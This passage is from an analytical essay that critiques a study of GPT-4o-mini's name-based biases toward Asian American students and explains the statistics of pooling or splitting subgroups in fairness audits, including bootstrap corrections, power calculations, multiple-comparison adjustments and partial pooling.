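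The second hypothesis failed, which is evidence against a uniform stereotype of Asian students in this model, at least if Thai names can stand in for Southeast Asia. The table also doesn't show a bamboo ceiling, since Chinese boys had the highest CEO rating of any group of boys. But the five groups rank in the same order on CEO ratings as on competition scores, and in nearly the same order on pay. The model may have applied one general ranking of the groups to all three measures. If so, the CEO prompt did little to test leadership separately.

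Only the gaps between groups are worth interpreting, because the absolute scores vary widely between models. Given the same competition prompt, Meta's Llama 3.2 predicted scores for boys that were roughly 30 to 45 points lower than GPT-4o-mini's, depending on the group. The published text sometimes reports the gaps as percentages when they are differences in points. It describes the school math score for Chinese names as 3.1% higher than for White names and the score for Thai names as 8.6% lower than for Chinese names. As percentages, these gaps would be about 3.7% and 9.8%.

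### Pay and Becker's coefficient

For pay, the percentages are real. They come from a formula known as the market discrimination coefficient, which Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo took from the economist Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination*, first published in 1957. The starting assumption is that two groups would earn the same wage if nobody discriminated. If $\pi_w$ is the wage of the better-paid group and $\pi_n$ the wage of the other, the coefficient is

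$$\text{MDC} = \frac{\pi_w - \pi_n}{\pi_n}$$

With Thai names as the comparison group, the coefficient for Chinese names is (20.4 − 17.9) / 17.9, or 0.14. It is 0.12 for White and Indian names and 0.03 for Hispanic names. So for the same internship, the model's suggested pay was 14% higher for a student with a Chinese name than for one with a Thai name, a difference that would total about $1,000 over ten full-time weeks.

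Assuming equal wages seems reasonable here, because the prompt gives no information about the students' skills that could justify a difference. But the coefficient measures only the size of a gap, not its cause. Becker argued that a group that discriminates in the market also lowers its own income. A language model loses no income when it suggests a low wage, so his formula applies to this experiment but most of his theory doesn't.

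### Differences between girls and boys

A girl's name changed the boys' average by the following amounts. "N.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Group | School math | Competition | Hourly pay | CEO rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +0.9 | −0.4 (n.s.) | −$0.30 | −0.1 |
| Indian | +1.4 | −1.0 | −$0.50 | −0.4 |
| White | +2.0 | +1.0 | −$0.20 | +1.1 |
| Hispanic | +1.9 | +0.3 | −$0.30 | +0.4 |
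| Thai | +0.6 | −0.2 (n.s.) | −$0.10 (n.s.) | +0.1 (n.s.) |

The model scored girls higher than boys in school math in every group, which matches real school grades. In the competition, girls kept this advantage only in the White and Hispanic groups. The model also suggested lower pay for girls than for boys, even though it predicted that girls would do better at school.

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo conclude that minority girls face a larger pay disadvantage than White girls. This is true of Indian girls, who lost 50 cents an hour compared with 20 cents for White girls. The conclusion is weakly supported for the Chinese and Hispanic groups, where the difference from White girls is 10 cents, and it does not hold for Thai girls, who lost the least of any group.

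Gender affected leadership ratings most for White names. White girls averaged 8.3 on the CEO rating, 1.1 points above White boys, while Chinese and Indian girls scored slightly below the boys in their groups. Chinese boys scored half a point above White boys, but Chinese girls scored 0.7 points below White girls. White and Chinese names therefore average about the same across both genders, which is why the first hypothesis didn't clearly fail for leadership. The experiment's closest result to a bamboo ceiling is that the model rated Chinese girls above White girls in math but below them as future executives.

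Since most real CEOs are men, it is unclear why a White girl's name would raise the rating. One guess is that OpenAI trained the model to avoid sexist answers and it overcorrected, but then it isn't clear why the correction didn't extend to Chinese and Indian girls.

### Western first names

Some Asian Americans have a Western first name and an Asian surname. To see what difference the first name makes, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo compared the original names with the 20,000 mixed ones on the two math prompts. Subtracting the averages in their table gives the effect of replacing the original first name with a White one:

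| Surname | Boys, school math | Girls, school math | Boys, competition | Girls, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −2.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Indian | −1.5 | −0.7 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Thai | +0.3 | +1.8 | +0.4 | +2.5 |
| Hispanic | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.1 |

They report that Western first names help Chinese girls, Thai girls and Thai boys. Only the gain for Thai girls is much above zero, and the table has no significance tests for these comparisons. They suggest that a Western name may protect Asian girls from stereotypes of submissiveness and quietness, while for Chinese boys and Indian students it weakens a stereotype of academic ability.

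A simpler explanation is that a White first name pulls the score toward the White average. This doesn't require the model to treat Asian girls' names specially. In this table, White boys averaged 81.2 in school math and 122.8 in the competition, and White girls averaged 85.0 and 123.1. All five changes larger than one point move toward these averages. For example, Indian boys started above the White average and dropped, and Thai girls started below it and rose.

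### Two sets of scores that disagree

The table on Western first names also lists the original, unmixed names, and their scores don't match the main results. These are the boys' averages from both:

| Group | School math, main table | School math, Western-name table | Competition, main table | Competition, Western-name table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.8 | 86.1 | 135.6 | 131.3 |
| Indian | 85.6 | 83.2 | 128.4 | 127.1 |
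| White | 84.7 | 81.2 | 133.9 | 122.8 |
| Hispanic | 82.2 | 80.8 | 122.9 | 122.2 |
| Thai | 79.2 | 80.8 | 113.2 | 121.8 |
| **White minus Thai** | **5.5** | **0.4** | **20.7** | **1.0** |

In the competition, the gap between White and Thai boys nearly disappears. The White average is 11.1 points lower than in the main table and the Thai average is 8.6 points higher, while the Hispanic average hardly changes. Indian boys go from 5.5 points behind White boys to 4.3 points ahead. Chinese names still come first and Thai names are still last or tied for last, but White, Hispanic and Thai boys are now within about a point of each other.

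The main finding depends on which set of numbers is used. In the first set, the model scores Thai students far below White ones. In the second, it gives Chinese and Indian students high scores and scores the other three groups of boys about the same. The results for mixed names fit the second set. A boy with a White first name and a Thai surname scored 81.1 in school math, compared with 81.2 for a boy with a fully White name.

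The Western-name result also depends on the baseline. With the main tables as the baseline, a White first name would raise Thai girls' competition scores by 9.3 points instead of 2.5. It would lower Chinese girls' scores by 4.2 points instead of raising them by 0.4, which reverses one of the claims in the paper's abstract. Comparing mixed and original names from the same table is surely the better choice, but it relies on numbers in which the Thai disadvantage is small.

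Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo don't mention the discrepancy. The spring workshop version contains the same conflicting numbers, also without explanation. Their follow-up study using GPT-4o-mini, *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI* (2026), doesn't address it either.

The regression can't have caused the difference. It returns plain averages for each group and gender, so adding the mixed names to the dataset wouldn't change the average for White boys. Either the model gave different answers in the two cases or one of the tables contains an error.

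If the answers really were different, one possible but unconfirmed reason is that the model scored several students in a single prompt. The published sample prompts include the phrases "the following students" and "a number for each student", but the paper doesn't report how many names each one contained. A model given Thai, White and Chinese names in one list might score them relative to each other, which would exaggerate the gaps. With a list of only Thai names, it would have no other group to compare them with.

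There is decent evidence that a list can affect scores this way. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had language models grade the same items in different random batches of 25. For short student answers and potentially harmful comments, reshuffling the batches changed 11–22% of the decisions made by five small models. One correct answer got full credit when graded alone but partial credit in two of three batches. The effect was much weaker for star ratings of reviews, where the right answer is more obvious. A model can't work out the right math score from a name, so its predictions may be especially easy to influence.

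But Xie and Alanwar also found that overall accuracy barely changed, so random batches would be unlikely to move a whole group's average by 11 points. For the conjecture to hold, the lists would have to differ systematically between the two tables, for example by mixing the groups in one and separating them in the other.

The wording or settings might also have changed between runs, or OpenAI might have updated the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) asked language models to make investment decisions about startups and repeated the test a year later. In one model still available under the same name, the preference for founders from elite universities had fallen by about a fifth. That change is smaller than the difference between the conflicting tables and happened over a longer period, since both tables were public by April 2025, about nine months after GPT-4o-mini came out.

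The follow-up helps a little in choosing between the two tables. In it, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo gave the model one name per prompt, so no name could affect another's score. With English prompts, Chinese names still ranked first or second in competition math, White names ranked third, and Thai names were at or near the bottom of nine groups. This supports the general order in the main tables, but it doesn't show whether the gap between White and Thai names is closer to 20 points or to one, which matters more to anyone worried about harm to Thai students.

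### How many names the experiment really tested

The 45,000 name variations are combinations of a much smaller number of names. Each group has 50 surnames, each paired with 100 different first names. If one Thai surname leads the model to give lower scores, 100 of the 5,000 Thai scores are affected. The 5,000 scores therefore contain much less information than scores for 5,000 unrelated names would.

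Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, works out how much this matters when two sets of items are crossed. His main example is customers who rate movies, but first names and surnames fit the same model:

$$X_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $X_{ij}$ is the score for first name $i$ with surname $j$, $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the effects of the two names, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever is left over. Call the variances of the last three parts $\sigma_A^2$, $\sigma_B^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. If $R$ first names and $C$ surnames appear in every combination, the variance of the average score is

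$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{RC}$$

An ordinary bootstrap, which resamples individual scores as if they were unrelated, instead gives approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + \sigma_E^2}{RC}$$

This divides the effects of the names by the number of combinations, when it should divide them by the number of names.

For boys in one group, $R$ and $C$ are both 50. Suppose each of the three parts has a standard deviation of 2 points in school math. (This figure is made up, since the paper doesn't report how much scores varied between names.) The ordinary bootstrap would give the group's average a standard error of 0.07 points, but the correct value would be 0.40. A gap between two groups would then have to exceed about 1.1 points to be statistically significant, compared with 0.2 points using the ordinary bootstrap.

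On these assumptions, the large gaps in the main table remain significant. White boys are 5.5 points ahead of Thai boys and 3.1 points behind Chinese boys, both well over the threshold. The 0.9-point lead of Indian boys over White boys would no longer be significant. Boys and girls in the same group share surnames, so the surname effects cancel when comparing them, and the threshold falls to about 0.8 points. In school math, the advantage of White, Hispanic and Indian girls over boys in the same group would still be significant, the Chinese girls' advantage would be borderline, and the Thai girls' would not be significant. The same threshold applies to the gains from replacing first names. The gain for Thai girls would still be significant, but the 0.3-point gains for Chinese girls and Thai boys would not.

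Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo don't say what their bootstrap resampled. If it was individual scores, as is standard, then their p-values are too small. The fix is cheap and needs no new answers from the model. Owen recommends resampling the first names and the surnames separately and keeping whatever combinations result, which gives a slightly cautious estimate of the uncertainty. (If the prompts did contain several names each, the scores within a prompt would be related as well, and this method wouldn't correct for that.)

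Other studies of language models show how large the correction can be. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Because answers to the same prompt resembled one another, the 2,400 answers provided only as much information as about 407 independent ones. In one test, *Framing the Narrative* (2026) combined up to 2,700 biographical profiles with 116 survey questions. After a correction for the repeated profiles and questions, the large effects remained significant, but several of the small effects of race and age did not.

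### Names with nothing else

The prompts contain only a name and a request for a number, which a better bootstrap wouldn't change. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo say they left out other details to avoid confounding factors and keep the number of variables manageable. They add that this design shows whether the name alone affects the model, before it has seen anything the student has done.

The first reason is fairly weak. An evaluator can avoid confounding by giving every student the same essay or transcript, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with résumés. The second is better, since an effect that does not appear with names alone is less likely to matter in a real application, and testing names alone is an easy way to look for one. But a model given only a name has nothing else to base a score on, so the effect could be much smaller once the prompt includes a page of algebra.

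People could also disagree about whether the guesses are unfair. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo argue that in a fair world, names without other information would not change expectations. They cite research by Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt, who found that the link between names and later outcomes disappeared after controlling for family background. That finding can also support the opposite conclusion, because if names are correlated with background, someone who knows only a student's name could use it to make slightly better predictions. Those predictions might be accurate on average and still be unfair to an individual student. The experiment can't distinguish a false stereotype from an accurate generalization, because it has no real scores for comparison.

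Extending the results from prediction to grading is harder to defend. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo warn about AI systems that give lower grades to students with certain names, but none of their four prompts contained work to grade. They concede that real students "are not graded solely on names". They plan to add writing samples and grading rubrics while changing only the name, but their 2026 follow-up still used names alone.

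Vohra and Ravikiran ran a similar test on other decisions. They put 40 names on otherwise identical job applications, credit files and emergency-room cases, and had five current models rate, approve or rank them. Their analysis also accounted for the repeated use of each name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. This suggests that name effects may be small when a model has a full application to read, although the use of newer models could also explain the result. The study provides little evidence about Thai names in particular, because it put all the Asian names in one group, where a preference for some nationalities could have canceled out a penalty for others.

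## The statistics of pooling and splitting groups

Preferences for some nationalities can cancel out penalties for others because a pooled average is a weighted average of the subgroup averages:

$$\bar{y} = \sum_g w_g\,\bar{y}_g$$

Here $\bar{y}_g$ is the average for subgroup $g$, and $w_g$ is its share of the sample. The shares add up to 1. If an evaluator reports only $\bar{y}$, readers can't see which subgroups the evaluator chose to include or how many people or names the evaluator chose to take from each.

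### Pooling the math scores

GPT-4o-mini's school math predictions for boys show how much this can hide. With equal numbers of Chinese, Indian and Thai names, the averages in Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo's main table give a pooled Asian average of

$$\frac{87.8 + 85.6 + 79.2}{3} = 84.2$$

White names averaged 84.7, so the pooled gap is half a point. The separate gaps are +3.1 for Chinese names, +0.9 for Indian names and −5.5 for Thai names. If each group's average had a standard error of 0.40, as in the earlier made-up example, the pooled gap would have to exceed about 0.9 points to be statistically significant, so the evaluator would report that the model treats Asian and White boys alike.

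Even the direction of the gap depends on the mix of Asian names in the sample. Suppose a share $t$ of the Asian names are Thai and the rest are half Chinese and half Indian. The pooled average is then $86.7 - 7.5t$, which falls below the White average once $t$ exceeds $2/7.5$, or about 27%. An evaluator with 20% Thai names would get an Asian average of 85.2 and conclude that the model favors Asian students. Another evaluator testing the same model with 40% Thai names would get 83.7 and conclude that it favors White students.

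Weighting the groups by their population shares gives a reasonable estimate for Asian Americans as a whole. If Chinese, Indian and Thai names stand in for East, South and Southeast Asian Americans, the pooled average is 84.5, just below the White average. But this figure describes none of the three groups, and it would be wrong for any school or employer whose applicants have a different mix.

(The example inherits the conflict between the two sets of published scores. In the set from the Western-name table, the pooled average is 83.4 and the White average is 81.2, so Asian names lead by 2.2 points. Thai names would have to make up about 90% of the sample to reverse that.)

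The same cancellation affects measures of accuracy. A risk score might predict a 10% chance of a heart attack for everyone in two equally large subgroups. If 6% of one subgroup and 14% of the other have a heart attack, the score is perfectly calibrated for the pooled group but too high for the first subgroup and too low for the second. A pooled true positive rate weights each subgroup by the number of its members who have the outcome rather than by its total size, so a subgroup with few such cases barely affects the rate.

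### Pooling selection rates

With selection rates, pooling can change whether a system passes a test. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, flags an impact ratio below 0.8. Here is an invented example of a résumé screener:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio, pooled | Impact ratio, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| All Asian | 1,000 | 284 | 28.4% | 0.95 | – |
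| East Asian | 500 | 160 | 32% | – | 1.00 |
| South Asian | 300 | 84 | 28% | – | 0.88 |
| Southeast Asian | 200 | 40 | 20% | – | 0.63 |

The pooled group passes easily, but Southeast Asian applicants are far below the threshold.

Splitting also changes the benchmark, because the impact ratio compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. The White group had the highest rate before the split, and the East Asian group has it afterward. If 25% of Southeast Asian applicants had advanced, their ratio would be 0.83 relative to White applicants but 0.78 relative to East Asian applicants. Whether they passed would therefore depend on whether the evaluator had also separated out East Asian applicants.

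Auditors sometimes compare selection rates by their difference instead of their ratio, which can give yet another result. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the four-fifths rule as a threshold of 0.2 on the difference between a group's selection rate and everyone else's. In the table, the Southeast Asian rate is about 10 percentage points below everyone else's, so this version of the rule wouldn't flag it. When selection rates are low, a difference of 0.2 is a much more lenient standard than a ratio of 0.8.

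### Variation within and between groups

How much an evaluator loses by pooling depends on how different the subgroups are. Statisticians measure this by splitting the total variance of the scores into two parts:

$$\sigma^2 = \underbrace{\sum_g w_g\,\sigma_g^2}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g w_g\,(\mu_g - \mu)^2}_{\text{between groups}}$$

The first part is the average variance within subgroups. The second is the variance of the subgroup averages $\mu_g$ around the overall average $\mu$.

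For the math scores, the three averages differ from 84.2 by +3.6, +1.4 and −5.0. The between-group variance is the mean of the squared differences, 13.3. The paper doesn't report the variance within groups. If it came from three sources with a standard deviation of 2 points each, as assumed earlier, it would be 12, and nationality would account for 53% of the total variance. If individual names instead varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the within-group variance would be 100, and nationality would account for 12%.

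The Thai disadvantage is 5.5 points in both cases. So when the between-group share of the variance is small, nationality is a poor guide to any one person's score, but the difference between groups can still be harmful. For example, in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, Yavuz and Kaplan (2026) built a synthetic population of US eighth graders to match published test results. Differences between states accounted for only about 3% of the variance in math scores, but because the scores had a standard deviation of 40 points, the state averages still had a standard deviation of about 7 points.

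An evaluator can check whether regional subgroups are fine enough by splitting the between-group variance into differences between regions and differences between nationalities in the same region. If most of the variance were between regions, reporting East, South and Southeast Asian results would be adequate. The income gap between Indian and Bangladeshi Americans, both South Asian groups, suggests that it often wouldn't be.

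### Smaller groups, wider intervals

The main cost of splitting is that each subgroup has less data. The standard error of a selection rate $p$ measured on $n$ people is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Halving the interval takes four times as many people.

Suppose an evaluator has a random sample of 1,000 Asian Americans that matches the national population, and the system selects 30% of every group:

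| Group | People in sample | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All Asian | 1,000 | ±2.8 points |
| Chinese | 220 | ±6.1 points |
| Indian | 210 | ±6.2 points |
| Filipino | 190 | ±6.5 points |
| Vietnamese | 90 | ±9.5 points |
| Korean | 80 | ±10.0 points |
| Japanese | 70 | ±10.7 points |

The pooled estimate is precise enough to be useful. For Korean applicants, the sample could hardly distinguish a rate of 30% from a rate of 21%, and the lower rate would fail the four-fifths rule. The intervals for Hmong and Cambodian applicants would be even wider.

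An evaluator can work out in advance how many people each group needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number per group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For rates of 30% and 24%, for example, which are at the four-fifths threshold, the formula gives about 855 people in each group. If the benchmark group is so large that its rate is practically certain, the smaller group still needs about 400. Detecting a larger gap takes far fewer people, such as 290 per group for 30% versus 20%.

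Official statistics often omit small groups. Yavuz and Kaplan report that the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the main US school testing program, publishes a group's average only if at least 62 of its students took the test. This minimum is meant to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. (The standard power formula gives 31 students for a comparison with a much larger group, so 62 makes sense if clustering in schools halves the information students provide.) In some years, the rule has left the scores of American Indian and Alaska Native students unpublished in more than 40 states.

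Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Ferrara and colleagues calculate these limits for their own test. If a system rejects half of all applicants, a group of 10 needs at least 9 rejections to show a significant disadvantage. If it rejects 90% of applicants, a group of 34 couldn't show one even if all 34 were rejected. At that rate, 35 rejections in a row would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time, which is the usual cutoff for one side of a 5% test. Many employers interview fewer than a tenth of applicants, so an employer with few Burmese applicants could reject all of them for a year without producing statistical evidence of bias.

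A result of "no significant difference" can therefore mean either that there is no disparity or that the sample was too small to reveal it. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a stress test of fairness audits on synthetic medical data, found that whether an audit detected a disparity depended heavily on the smallest disparity the sample could reveal. The number of significant results for a characteristic had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of its disparity, and of 0.78 with that size divided by the smallest detectable disparity. The paper also points out that the effective sample for a true positive rate is the number of people who have the outcome. If 5% of 1,000 Filipino patients have a heart attack, an estimate of how many the model missed is based on 50 people.

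For name-substitution tests, the sample size that matters most is the number of different names. If first names and surnames each shift scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, as assumed earlier, a test needs about 32 first names and 32 surnames per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap between two groups. Detecting a 1-point gap with the same probability takes about 126 of each. Finding that many is feasible for Thai names, but some smaller groups might not have enough distinctive surnames.

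Collecting more data doesn't correct a biased sampling method. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) demonstrated this with user ratings of language models in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They sampled responses that users had rejected about twice as often as they sampled other responses. As they collected more ratings, the bias remained and the confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value. An evaluator who finds Hmong patients only through one hospital, or Thai names only through competition delegates, could have the same problem.

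### False alarms from many comparisons

Splitting also increases the number of tests. If an evaluator compares $m$ groups with a benchmark at the 5% level and none of them really differs, the chance of at least one false alarm is about $1 - 0.95^m$. This is 14% for three regional subgroups, 40% for ten nationalities and 88% for the 41 Asian groups in recent census data. (The formula treats the tests as independent, which isn't quite true when they share a benchmark.)

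The problem is worse for evaluators who report only the largest gap. If ten groups of 50 people each have a true selection rate of 30%, the highest observed rate will typically be around 40% and the lowest around 20% by chance alone, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.5. A system that treats every group the same would therefore fail the four-fifths rule almost every time.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten groups, a gap counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.005. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but it requires about 70% more people per group for the same chance of detecting a real gap. In the example with rates of 30% and 24%, the number needed in each group rises from about 855 to about 1,450.

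The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups that the evaluator flags, rather than the chance of having any. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

and flags the first $k$ groups. Suppose six nationalities have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045, 0.20 and 0.60. Without correction, the evaluator would flag four of them. Benjamini–Hochberg flags three, because 0.021 is below 3/6 × 0.05 = 0.025 but 0.045 is above 4/6 × 0.05 = 0.033. Bonferroni flags only the first.

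Audits of language models need some correction like this because they test many combinations of settings as well as groups. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), a study of hiring tasks, compared summaries across six models, five measures, four pairs of groups and eight combinations of settings. That makes 960 tests, of which about 48 would be significant by chance at the 5% level. The study reports results with both corrections.

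The usual proof that Benjamini–Hochberg is valid for fairness audits, given in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), assumes that the groups don't overlap and that the benchmark is known exactly. Asian subgroups often do overlap, since someone of Chinese and Filipino descent may belong to both groups, and an audit may test both "Southeast Asian" and "Vietnamese." Benjamini–Hochberg often works reasonably well with related tests, so overlap is more a reason for caution than a reason to avoid the method.

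Correcting for multiple comparisons leaves little power when there are many groups and little data. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) simulated an audit of 1,000 people in 26 groups, or about 38 people per group. It treated disparities of up to a quarter of a standard deviation as acceptable. Half the groups were at that limit, and the other half had a disparity twice as large. A strict test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction detected only 19% of the groups that were over the limit. A more sensitive test detected 58%, but about 16% of the groups it flagged were false alarms, compared with 4% for the strict test. Tang and colleagues suggest the sensitive test for early warnings and the strict one for formal findings.

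Their use of a tolerance solves a different problem. A large enough sample makes even trivial differences statistically significant. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, Hispanic girls led Hispanic boys by a statistically significant 0.3 points in a competition marked out of 150. A test for gaps larger than, say, 2 points would ignore this difference. The result can then depend heavily on the tolerance chosen. When Tang and colleagues reanalyzed the COMPAS data, they found with 90% confidence that "high-risk" labels were correct more often for Black defendants than for White ones, by at least 2.5 percentage points. That shows a violation if the tolerance is 1 point but not if it is 3.

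### Partial pooling

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between one Asian average and a separate, noisy estimate for every nationality. Partial pooling moves each subgroup's estimate toward a common average, and moves it further when the subgroup has less data. In the standard version, which Kawano and colleagues build on, the estimate for subgroup $i$ is

$$\hat\theta_i = \gamma_i z_i + (1-\gamma_i)\,\mu, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + d_i}$$

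Here $z_i$ is the subgroup's own result, $\mu$ is the common average, $d_i$ is the sampling variance of $z_i$, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true subgroup values.

Suppose selection rates average 28% across Asian subgroups and the true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, so $\tau^2$ is 16. The evaluator has 400 Chinese applicants, 32% of whom advanced, and 25 Hmong applicants, of whom three, or 12%, advanced:

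| Group | Applicants | Own rate | Sampling variance | Weight on own rate | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 400 | 32% | 5.0 | 0.76 | 31.0% |
| Hmong | 25 | 12% | 80.6 | 0.17 | 25.3% |

If the White selection rate is 30%, partial pooling raises the Hmong impact ratio from 0.40 to 0.84, which turns a clear failure into a pass. This may well be right, because three successes out of 25 is weak evidence and one or two more would have changed the ratio considerably. But if the screener does reject Hmong applicants unusually often, the method has hidden the disparity that the evaluator split the category to find. The partially pooled estimate should at least come with its interval, which runs from about 18% to 32% and includes many selection rates that would fail.

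An evaluator can also account for region when pooling groups. In Kawano and colleagues' extension for nested categories, each estimate is the sum of an overall level, an effect for the broader category and an effect for the narrower one. The estimate for Hmong applicants would then move toward the average for their region as well as the Asian average. The result would depend on whether the evaluator counted the Hmong as East or Southeast Asian.

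The evaluator also has to estimate $\tau^2$ from how much the subgroup results vary beyond sampling error, which is hard to estimate well from a few subgroups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the James–Stein estimator that multiplies the adjustment by the number of groups minus three, so it would leave the results unchanged if the only subgroups were East, South and Southeast Asian.

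The gains can be large when there are more groups. Herlihy and colleagues tested several methods on a model that predicted whether diabetes patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. They split samples of 5,000 patients into 32 groups by race, age and gender, and nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients. Their own regression method, James–Stein and a related Bayesian method were all much more accurate than separate estimates, especially for the small groups. The regression method also made confidence intervals up to 20% narrower without making them wrong more often. The study's race categories were African American, Hispanic, white and other, so we can't tell from it how well the method would work for Asian patients, let alone Hmong patients.

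Similar methods have been used for longer in other fields. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) reports that statisticians apply them to clinical trials with 10 to 30 subgroups and that regulators discuss them in guidance. In fairness research, *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) recommends a related approach for groups with little data.

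Yavuz and Kaplan provide the clearest warning, and some of their results are for Asian students. They simulated tests in which some racial groups had fewer than 62 students in a state, then estimated those groups' averages with a standard partial-pooling model. The model's 95% intervals contained the true average 72% of the time across the ten states most typical of the country and only 50% of the time across the ten least typical. A more flexible model, which separately estimated how much each characteristic's effect varied between states, reached 93% in both cases.

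For Asian students in Arizona, about 25 of whom were in each sample, switching from the standard model to the flexible one raised the share of intervals that contained the true value from 69% to 96%, but it also raised the average error from 3.6 to 6.6 points. An evaluator who wants the best single guess for each group might prefer the standard model. One who wants to know whether a group is being harmed needs reliable intervals, and should probably accept the larger error.

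### Splitting for training and for evaluation

Partial pooling improves the measurement of a system, and pooling groups during training can also improve the system itself. In Wang and colleagues' census experiment, models trained with Asian and Pacific Islander people pooled into one or two groups surprisingly sometimes treated the most finely divided groups more equally than models trained with more than ten groups.

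Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary neural network with five fairness algorithms, repeating each run on five random splits of the data. They included only groups with at least 300 people, including at least 30 with the outcome and 30 without it. This excluded the smallest communities, for which a model trained on fine labels would be most likely to overfit. The researchers expect fine labels to be safer in methods that only adjust a finished model's outputs, because those methods learn just one or two numbers per group.

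Another of their experiments suggests a way to decide which groups can share a label. They trained models on one group at a time and tested each on Black women, measuring performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks someone with the outcome above someone without it. For predicting income, models trained on White women did about as well as models trained on Black women (77% and 75%). For predicting travel time to work, the models trained on White women did worse (63% and 67%). An evaluator could run the same check by training on Chinese Americans and testing on Vietnamese Americans. The check would have to be repeated for each task, since the results differed between income and travel time.

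Wang and colleagues advise evaluating on the finest groups available, which is consistent with these training results. Coarse labels can help a model learn from more data, but checking whether they did requires evaluating on finer groups. They also advise against relying only on the largest gap between any two groups, because it ignores the groups whose results fall between the highest and lowest. For example, a system with true positive rates of 10%, 20% and 80% has the same largest gap as one with rates of 10%, 60% and 80%, although the first fails two groups and the second fails one.

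### Where splitting should stop

A common objection to splitting groups is that it has no natural end. If "Asian" is too broad, so is "Indian", which includes Gujarati and Tamil speakers, recent immigrants and people born in Texas. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) show that three yes-or-no characteristics, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities combine into 2,592 groups. At the extreme, each group is one person, for whom a classifier's accuracy is either 0% or 100%, so comparing groups becomes meaningless.

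The objection is right that statistics alone can't identify the right level of grouping, but this is as much a problem for merging groups as for splitting them. Someone who finds three Asian subgroups arbitrary could also find a single Asian category arbitrary and merge it with every other minority. Fairness research has often done this. Wang and colleagues point out that IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit divides race into White and non-White. They also found that only 16 of 26 widely cited papers proposing fairness algorithms had methods that could handle more than two groups.

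Wang and colleagues propose choosing groups based on the setting. When the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced intersectionality, she compared Black and White men and women because discrimination law was failing Black women in particular. By the same reasoning, a hiring audit should separate the nationalities that employers might treat differently.

One possible statistical rule is to keep splitting only while the differences between groups exceed what sampling error would produce. This works well for large groups, but small groups would almost never meet the threshold, so they would almost never get their own results.

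Some computer scientists have tried to avoid the choice by protecting a very large collection of groups at once. Michael Kearns and colleagues worried about "fairness gerrymandering", in which a system looks fair by race and by gender but not for combinations of the two. As Ferrara and colleagues present it, their criterion requires that for every group $S$ in the collection,

$$|\text{rate}(S) - \text{rate}(\text{everyone else})| \times \Pr(S) \le \gamma$$

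where $\Pr(S)$ is the group's share of the population and $\gamma$ is the tolerance. An algorithm searches the collection for violations, so nobody has to test the groups one by one.

Multiplying by $\Pr(S)$ makes the criterion possible to estimate because it relaxes the requirement for groups with little data. Himmelreich and colleagues object that it also lowers the standard for the groups that most need protection. If the tolerance is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, since even the largest possible gap passes. In the invented hiring example, Southeast Asians were a tenth of all applicants, so their 10-point disadvantage would count as 1 point. Developers could also pass more easily by collecting less data on a group they serve badly.

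Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a similar guarantee for calibration, called multicalibration. It requires that among people in any group $S$ in the collection who receive the predicted risk $v$, the outcome really does occur about $v$ of the time:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,Y - v \mid X \in S,\ f(X) = v\,]\,\big| \le \alpha$$

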